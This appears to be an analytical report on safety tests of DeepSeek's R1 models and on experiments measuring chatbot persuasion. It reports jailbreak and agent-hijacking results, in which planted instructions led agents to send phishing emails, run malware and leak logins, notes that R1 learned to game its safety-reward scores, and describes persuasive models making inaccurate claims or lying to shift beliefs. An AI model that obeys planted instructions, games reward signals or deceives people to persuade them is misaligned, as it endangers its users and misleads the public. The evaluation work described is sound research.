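Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translated some of the reactions. One WeChat account agreed that AI safety matters but warned against using it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards because, in one interview, he called DeepSeek's model unsafe, supported export controls and invited Chinese engineers to work in the United States. A third read him as saying that containing China mattered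 more than AI safety, and thought this subtly shifted responsibility for AI risks onto China.

The charge that export controls were a motive is fair, though Amodei had hardly hidden it. He told ChinaTalk that he wanted the United States to be perhaps two years ahead, so that its companies could spend some of that time making their models safe. The double-standards charge is weaker, because someone can consistently want DeepSeek's engineers to take safety more seriously and want the company to get fewer chips. In the translated comments, nobody disputes the measurement by saying that R1 did refuse such questions. That objection would have been more damaging, but other people's tests give it little support.

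### Security vendors, academics and DeepSeek's own figures

Two security companies published tests of R1 within about two weeks of its release. Cisco, working with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, reported that an automated attack got R1 to comply with all 50 test prompts drawn from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Enkrypt AI, a start-up, reported that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output and 3.5 times as likely to produce content related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

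Both companies sell products that protect AI systems, so they benefit from alarming results. Cisco recorded no refusals in 50 attempts, which means the true refusal rate under that attack was probably below about 7 per cent. But Enkrypt AI's ratios mean little without the underlying rates, since 3.5 times a very small number is still small. Neither company showed that the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

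Academic researchers with no competing product reached a similar conclusion about R1's safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025), a study of how the model reasons, found that R1 gave harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base. The researchers were not surprised, because they thought R1 had not had extensive safety training. They also suggested that training a model to reason might itself weaken its safeguards.

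DeepSeek eventually published its own figures in a long safety report, included in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, and the company added details about safety in response to the journal's reviewers. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. For the safety report, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. It then combined similar questions with 2,232 templates designed to get around safeguards, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

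| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

These figures largely support the critics. R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of the attacks, close to Cisco's 100 per cent, and it was clearly less safe than V3, as the academic study had suggested. For direct questions, though, R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had been selling for months. R1 was weak mostly when someone was trying to get around its safeguards.

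The second row shows the results for DeepSeek's own service, which compares each user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. It sends any matching conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which checks it against 11 written rules and decides whether to withdraw the answer. When the model was under attack, this filter raised the share of rejected requests from 2 to 87 per cent. The filter is separate from the model, so someone who downloads R1 gets the results in the first row unless they build a filter themselves. DeepSeek recommends that other companies running the model do so, but a person planning to misuse it has no reason to.

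In DeepSeek's tests, 28.9 per cent of R1's answers to questions about illegal and criminal behaviour were unsafe without the filter, the highest rate of any model in the comparison. With the filter, the rate fell to 6.6 per cent. DeepSeek says that R1 performs exceptionally well in this category, but that description fits only the filtered result.

The company also objected, reasonably, to how people read HarmBench scores. Without its filter, R1 scored 35 out of 100 for safety on HarmBench, and DeepSeek attributes much of the shortfall to copyright, for example when R1 wrote out song lyrics on request. Reproducing lyrics may cause legal trouble, but it is not a dangerous capability. General safety scores can therefore exaggerate the danger or miss it. DeepSeek's safety report covers its filter, public tests, tests using its own questions, tests in 50 languages and attacks on the safeguards,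 but it includes no test of what R1 knows about dangerous biology.

R1 had safety training, but apparently not enough to withstand attacks. According to the expanded paper, DeepSeek labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and used them to train a second model to score the safety of R1's answers. It applied this kind of feedback only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because longer use tended to teach R1 to game the scores.

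### How much biology did R1 know?

No disinterested organization seems to have published a full biosecurity test of R1 in early 2025, when millions of people began using it. R1 also seems to have no published score from that period on the Virology Capabilities Test, RAND's biology benchmarks or WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For several months, the public evidence on R1's ability in this area came almost entirely from Anthropic.

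The two closest substitutes appeared that summer, and both tested R1-0528 instead of the original R1. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published in July, assessed 18 Chinese, American and French models. It sorted risks into green, yellow and red zones, with yellow meaning that a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed work. It found no model in the red zone for any risk.

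A Chinese institution was also unwilling to call most current models safe in this area, which weakens the argument that worries about R1 were merely American industrial policy. But its conclusion covered most of the models in the test, among them products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it gives no reason to single out R1.

OpenAI published the other evaluation in August, as part of its case for releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes four biology tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio. One was a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with 101 questions that need no images. The others covered work with particular pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, and rare specialist knowledge. OpenAI compared R1-0528 with o3 and with versions of gpt-oss that it had trained for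 the worst case. Those versions did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 percentage points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

R1-0528 was therefore not far behind o3, which had outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists on the full virology test. Anthropic's result, in which R1-0528 scored about 22 and Sonnet 4 over 80, seems to conflict with this, most likely because the tests measured different things. SecureBio's tests consist of questions about biology, whereas Anthropic's low score came from evaluations related to designing and acquiring pathogens. Clark's exception fits this explanation, since R1 also did well there on difficult questions. R1-0528 may have known a great deal but been poor at using that knowledge in longer tasks.

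The two companies also had opposite incentives. Anthropic was arguing that Chinese developers were behind and that export controls should keep them there. OpenAI wanted to show that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models people could already download, which was easier to argue if R1-0528 did well. Each company's figures suited its argument, but that doesn't prove that either company skewed its results.

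The two rivals roughly agreed on the overall level of danger. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level for biological risk, and R1-0528 scored lower than versions of gpt-oss that did about as well as o3. This is consistent with Clark's statement that the R1 models created no materially new risk. However, Wallace and colleagues say they underestimate what the rival open models could do in the worst case, because they did not give R1-0528 the same extra training as gpt-oss.

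Wallace and colleagues also point out that if each open model is judged only against those already available, a series of small increases in capability could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking reckless. R1 had become one of the models used for comparison, and DeepSeek could not withdraw it.

Running R1 on the old tests to fill the gap would now be less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in such tests no longer reveal much about differences between models, and that recent progress shows up mainly on the difficult ones.

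Testing of newer open models has become more systematic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares its model with 12 others, including three from DeepSeek's V4 series, using the same four SecureBio tests that OpenAI had used on R1-0528. For the test of rare specialist knowledge, it separately reports how often each model refused and how accurate it was when it answered. Publishing those two numbers for R1 in January 2025 would have settled much of the argument over what its low refusal rate meant.

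## The US government's tests of DeepSeek and the company's reply

Most of the early test results for R1 came from companies with a commercial interest in the results. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own. CAISI has no chatbot to promote, but it was not neutral either. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and the department's announcement refers to "adversary AI".

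According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of them measured performance. The announcement's other findings concern security, political bias and how widely people use the models.

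### Hacking ability

The best American model outscored DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". The announcement does not make clear whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. CAISI later published many of the individual scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The table shows the percentage scores for four of the tests.

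| Model | CVE-Bench (hacking) | Cybench (hacking) | GPQA (science) | OTIS-AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 86.9 | 91.9 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 72.6 | 58.3 |

CVE-Bench is the Illinois group's test of critical web flaws, and Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises. The best American model scored 30 percentage points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench and 33.5 points higher on Cybench, and solved over 80 per cent more tasks on each. The figure of "over 20%" therefore understates the gap on these two tests, whether it means percentage points or a relative difference.

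Some of the Cybench exercises have solutions online, and an agent with internet access can look them up, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024. CAISI checked the records of its agents' attempts for this, and NIST reports three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution and none for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. Even if these were three separate exercises that GPT-5 could not have solved otherwise, discounting them would lower its score by at most 7.5 points and leave it 26 points ahead of V3.1.

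The American model gpt-oss, which anyone can download, had the best hacking scores of the open-weight models and beat every DeepSeek model on both tests. On ability alone, an attacker looking for a free model had little reason to choose DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek was improving quickly, and R1-0528, released about four months after R1, scored more than twice as high on Cybench.

### Planted instructions and malicious requests

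The differences in security were much larger. One test measured susceptibility to agent hijacking, which NIST describes as inserting malicious instructions into material an agent may read, such as an email or website, to make it act against its user's wishes. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

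The announcement does not give the rates behind this ratio. If the American agents followed 1 planted instruction in 100, R1-0528 followed about 12, but if they followed 8, it followed about 96. Either rate should worry a company that builds agents on DeepSeek's models. This problem differs from a dangerous capability because it mainly puts the agent's own user at risk, and the attacker doesn't need to use DeepSeek.

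In the other security test, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common technique for getting around safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that the requests concerned hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds, and that one DeepSeek model complied with all of them. CAISI's announcement does not assess how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

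The 94 per cent is close to DeepSeek's own figure. Thirteen days earlier, the company had reported in *Nature* that R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of attacks. The two tests used different questions and probably different attacks, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but the company and a government with strong reason to criticise it both found that the safeguards mostly failed.

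DeepSeek's figure is for R1 without its filter, and CAISI's may be too. CAISI did not explain in the announcement how it ran the models. For a later evaluation, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers. If it did the same in 2025, the 94 per cent figure is a poor guide to how DeepSeek's own app would respond. Commercial American models usually come with their developers' filters, so part of the gap might then reflect how the companies release their models, not how they train them. The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which people can also download, but the announcement has no separate figure for it.

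None of the published key findings concerns biological weapons. The benchmarks that CAISI's later reports identify as part of this evaluation cover hacking, programming, mathematics and academic knowledge. GPQA includes graduate-level biology questions, but it is a general science test. CAISI therefore did not publicly check Anthropic's claim that R1 answered most questions about biological weaponization, though as a government body, it could have repeated such a test without publishing the questions.

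### The Commerce Secretary's interpretation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made claims in the announcement that went beyond what the tests measured. He said that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek far behind, and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

"Dominates" fairly describes the hacking scores but not the others. V3.1 and R1-0528 both beat Opus 4 and gpt-oss on the science and mathematics tests in the table, and only GPT-5 beat them on all four tests. The evaluators were more cautious, calling their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

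The word "dangerous" covers several separate problems. Weak safeguards mainly endanger the people whom a malicious user might target, while hijacking endangers the user. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, which raises a concern about political influence. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected to online claims that China was spying through the weights and correctly pointed out that CAISI's report contains no evidence of backdoors or malicious code. However, an agent that readily follows planted instructions can give away a user's passwords without any backdoor.

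The finding on downloads may matter more for misuse than either of Lutnick's claims. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, and DeepSeek cannot add safeguards to the downloaded copies.

### Tests by other governments

No other government seems to have published a test that identifies R1 by name. The UK AI Security Institute was well placed to run one, but Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* reports that it had published only two detailed evaluations, of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute had also tested 22 models it did not name, and had got past the safeguards of every model it tested.

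The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a report that combines two years of testing to identify overall trends. R1 may be among the anonymous models, but readers cannot judge it from the pooled results. Anonymity might help the institute get access to unreleased models, but that would not justify withholding results for R1, which the institute could download.

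### DeepSeek's assessment of its own model

DeepSeek does not seem to have answered CAISI publicly. It had already published its fullest statement on safety with *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* on 17 September. In the expanded version of the paper, the company rates R1's built-in safety as "moderate", comparable to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It says that a separate filter, which it calls a risk control system, raises the model's safety to a superior standard.

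R1 scored close to GPT-4o on most of DeepSeek's tests. On six public safety benchmarks, R1 without the filter averaged 85.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 92.2. Nearly all of that difference came from HarmBench, where DeepSeek blames copyright questions, and both models averaged 96.1 on the other five. On DeepSeek's own questions, translated into 50 languages, R1 scored 74.2 per cent and GPT-4o 75.2. But when someone attacked the safeguards, R1 was almost three times as likely as GPT-4o to give an unsafe answer. An overall rating of "moderate" obscures that result, which is the most relevant to deliberate misuse.

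DeepSeek has a reasonable argument that R1 should be compared with other companies' models with its own filter on, because DeepSeek's figures for those models include whatever filters the companies use. With the filter, R1 withstood attacks better than any other company's model in the test. But the filter makes the service less helpful. It raised the share of direct questions that R1 rejected from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a similar rate of unsafe answers but rejected only 3.6 per cent. All of these questions touched on sensitive subjects, but DeepSeek itself would rather a model explain the risk than flatly refuse.

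People who run R1 themselves do not get this protection, because a download contains only R1's parameters. To reproduce the filter, an operator would have to write a keyword list and run a reviewing model alongside R1. DeepSeek's reviewing model is V3, which is as large as R1, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek has published the instructions it gives V3, so a company with enough computing power could build something similar.

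Some of R1's unsafe material also appears in the reasoning it writes out before answering. Without the filter, R1 scored 35 on HarmBench when the graders could see the reasoning and 58 when they could not. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the output safer, but anyone who controls the computer running R1 can always read it.

DeepSeek concedes two other points that its critics had made or implied. It accepts that users could weaken a public model's safeguards by training it further, and it warns that R1's stronger reasoning makes the dangerous plans it produces under attack, such as plans for manufacturing explosives, more practical to carry out. The second point is a claim about R1's ability, which most outside tests had not established. No test in DeepSeek's safety report measures that ability, so the claim is better read as a warning than as a finding.

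*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* discusses an academic commentary that criticised the *Nature* paper for limited safety evaluations and for disclosing too little about its training data. The first complaint seems fair on dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek ran many safety tests, but these classified answers as safe, unsafe or refused, without checking whether the unsafe answers would work.

### A test in Chinese

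In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) report what they believed was the first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese. The researchers, who work for the state-owned telecommunications company China Unicom, accepted the American criticism. Their introduction cites Cisco's result and calls the flaws it revealed critical. Their own test follows a Chinese government standard for generative AI services and covers discrimination, "violation of values", commercial violations, infringement of rights and the requirements of particular services.

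In the first part, models had to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions. R1 got 71 per cent right, compared with 84 per cent for V3 and 91 per cent for the best comparison model, from Alibaba's Qwen series. The second part consisted of risky questions that a model should decline. R1 declined 68 per cent of them, V3 60 per cent and the best Qwen model 78 per cent. The comparison models were all Chinese and much smaller than R1, so the results do not show how R1 would have done against American models.

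R1 declined only two-thirds of the risky questions but had a harm rate of zero by the researchers' own scoring, another case where a low refusal rate did not mean harmful answers. The zero is a little hard to believe, because in one of their examples of bad behaviour R1 describes ways to achieve age discrimination.

The test also defines safety partly in political terms. One question is whether someone who posts evidence that the disputed Ren'ai Reef belongs to the Philippines is inciting secession. The researchers' correct answer is yes, so they marked V3's answer of no as a mistake. R1 restated China's claims in the South China Sea without choosing an option, and they considered this safe. CAISI's test of Communist Party narratives might well have counted the same response against R1. Neither judgement has much to do with whether a model can help someone break into a computer or make a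 weapon. The Shanghai laboratory's study of R1-0528 and 17 other models addresses that question more directly.

### CAISI's later tests

CAISI has continued to test Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on V3.1 overall, though it also scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, at 50.5 per cent. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, puts DeepSeek's newer model about eight months behind the leading American ones. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro could solve 32 per cent of a harder set of hacking exercises, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

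CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a similar American one, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. CAISI published the later result even though it favored DeepSeek, so it was probably not just choosing findings to suit the Commerce Department.

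By July 2026, CAISI was also testing biological safeguards. NIST reports that, as part of an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI asked several models, including DeepSeek V4, a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the models complied and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

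## Experiments on how well chatbots persuade

Persuasion experiments measure changes in the people who talk to a model, so they usually need hundreds or thousands of volunteers. Five large studies from 2024 and 2025 found that a few minutes with a chatbot could change people's stated views on public policy, conspiracy theories and election candidates, as well as their answers to quiz questions. Their results differ on whether a chatbot persuades better when it has personal information about the user. None showed that a chatbot had changed an election result.

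### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. On a scale from 0 to 100, an average shift of 10 points could come from nearly everyone moving a little, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Some movement would happen without any persuasion, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. If researchers recruit only people with strong beliefs, the second ratings will tend to be a little weaker by chance alone. They therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, which has no conversation or talks about something else. The effect is

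E = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

A control group shows whether the chatbot persuaded people. To find out whether a person could have done as well, researchers also need to compare the chatbot with human persuaders or existing campaign material, which is the closest these experiments come to measuring uplift. Few studies make both comparisons and also contact participants again weeks later to find out whether the change lasted.

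### GPT-4 against human debaters

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, compared how persuasive GPT-4 and people were in live debates. Their first results, in March 2024, covered 820 people. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people and 600 debates, with nearly identical results. The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes, arguing a randomly assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

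When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who did not have them. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 26 to 161 per cent. Against the same baseline, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher for GPT-4 without the facts and 15.7 per cent lower for human opponents with them, but neither difference was statistically significant.

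An 81 per cent increase in the odds of agreement is much smaller than an 81-point increase in the percentage of people who agree. If a share p of people agree, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose 30 of every 100 people end up agreeing with a human opponent, so the odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 per cent gives 0.78, which corresponds to 0.78 ÷ 1.78, or about 44 people in every 100, an increase of 14 percentage points. If only 10 in 100 had agreed with the human, the same change in odds would raise the number to about 17.

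Salvi and colleagues also write that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. This matches 1.812 ÷ 2.812, so it seems to be the same result in another form. The figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, so it isn't the share of all debates that GPT-4 won.

The experiment had no group that skipped the debate, which matters because debating tended to harden people's views. On a five-point scale, participants in the 2024 version moved an average of 0.22 points away from a human opponent's position and 0.14 points towards GPT-4's when it had their personal data. Most of the 0.36-point gap therefore came from participants moving away from human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they had to write their own arguments before reading their opponent's.

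The human debaters were also a fairly weak comparison, because they had only four minutes to write an opening argument, often for a position they did not hold. When Salvi and colleagues counted only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4's advantage remained, but the sample was small and the confidence interval ran from 6 to 367 per cent.

### Paid persuaders and campaign advertisements

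In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid the human persuaders for success so that they would try harder. People taking an online quiz talked to either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether the answer was right or wrong. Because the researchers know the correct answers to a quiz, they can measure harm as well as persuasion. But people probably give up a guess about a quiz question more easily than a political opinion.

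*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the models moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, including Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model and Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris one.

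Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers usually find for video advertisements. Advertisements are a meaningful comparison for a campaign, but the figures for them came from earlier experiments, with different participants and often different elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticised such indirect comparisons, tested chatbots against ordinary campaign advertisements in the same study, and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative. A campaign would still have to get voters to start a conversation with a chatbot, whereas it can show an advertisement to people who did not ask for it.

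*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that directly compared how well chatbots and people persuade. The results varied widely, and people were more persuasive in some studies. Differences in context explained much of the variation, so the result of any one experiment, including Salvi and colleagues', is a poor guide to how well a chatbot would persuade on another subject or against better opponents.

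### Conspiracy beliefs

The largest shifts came from a study with a socially useful aim. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it by responding to that evidence, in three rounds that took about eight minutes in total. The control group talked to the same model about something unrelated. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

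In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Belief also fell slightly in the control groups, by 1 and 3 per cent, so measuring only the treated groups would have exaggerated the effect.

Costello and colleagues report that average belief fell by about 20 per cent of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the participants who discussed their theory with the model ended up leaning against it, below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The effect was weaker, at about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

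The original analysis contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning to readers about inconsistent screening of participants and a programming mistake that added stray rows to the public dataset (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. The point estimates above come from the uncorrected version, so their exact values may have changed. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is better evidence than a reanalysis of the same data (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

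The model's arguments seem to matter more than the fact that they come from a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that talking with the AI also reduced these beliefs when participants thought it was human. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them.

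### Does personal information help?

Salvi and colleagues' paper became well known for its claim about personalization, which means using information about a person to choose arguments for them. Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human debaters. In the published paper, they also reported that it did significantly better than GPT-4 without the data (p = 0.04).

The second claim rested on a calculation error, which Salvi and colleagues (2026) reported in an *Author Correction* published in September. The correct value was p = 0.07. They estimate that personal data raised the odds of agreement by 48.7 per cent, with an interval from a 3 per cent decrease to a 128 per cent increase. They now say the comparison cannot establish an advantage from personalization. The data are consistent with a large benefit or with none. GPT-4 with personal data still beat the human debaters, but its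 general skill at arguing may explain much of that.

Earlier work also produced mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, which covered studies with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote for particular psychological profiles influenced people more than generic ones. But Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that GPT-4's political messages were not significantly more persuasive when tailored to people's demographic and political details.

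Hackenburg then led a much larger study at the UK AI Security Institute, with several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* in December. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people 11.8 points relative to the control group.

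The researchers could compare several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. The table shows how many points each added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
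| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (developers' own finished models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information had a small but real effect, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6 points. They tried three methods, none of which added more than 1 point. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, and the other two also used details such as age, gender and party to train the system. This is much stronger evidence than Salvi and colleagues' comparison, which had 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups. Since the correction, the two studies no longer clearly conflict, because an effect this small would fit well within Salvi and colleagues' interval.

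Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as personalization. A chatbot with no advance information about a person can still adapt to each reply. GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message, and that advantage probably includes much of the benefit of adapting to the person. Advance information may matter more for written messages like those that Matz and colleagues tested, because the model cannot learn from replies. The conspiracy study relied heavily on each person's own reasons but did not test a version without them.

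These experiments don't rule out a larger benefit from richer data. Salvi and colleagues used six demographic facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues used nine plus the person's views on the issue. A company with years of someone's messages would know much more, but that might not lead to better arguments.

### Small models that argue as well as large ones

The result for open-weight models matters more for misuse than the result for personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. For each reply, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidates and the second model chose one. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop shifted people's views by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

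Copying this method would take more than a laptop, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o and needed data from tens of thousands of paid conversations. OpenAI could in principle have refused to run it. A group with money could train an open-weight substitute, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test one. The simplest method, telling the model to use facts and evidence, needs no training and gave nearly the same improvement.

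Computing power plays a smaller role. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had already trained for conversation, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, which is too uncertain to establish a link. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet they differed by 3.5 points. This suggests a developer can make a model noticeably more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

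### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive models tended to make the most factual claims. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight persuasion strategies tested, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Strategies from psychology, such as appealing to the person's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

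The researchers then assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers. The methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. A likely explanation is that a model under pressure to produce many supporting facts runs short of good ones and starts to use weak or invented ones. David Rand, who worked on this study and the election experiments, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

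*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) on the two December papers, points out that chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), they noted that this happened even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful. Such an instruction may not be enough if the model's knowledge is uneven.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate deception by having a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory to 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. When allowed to lie, models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. Participants who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted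 AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

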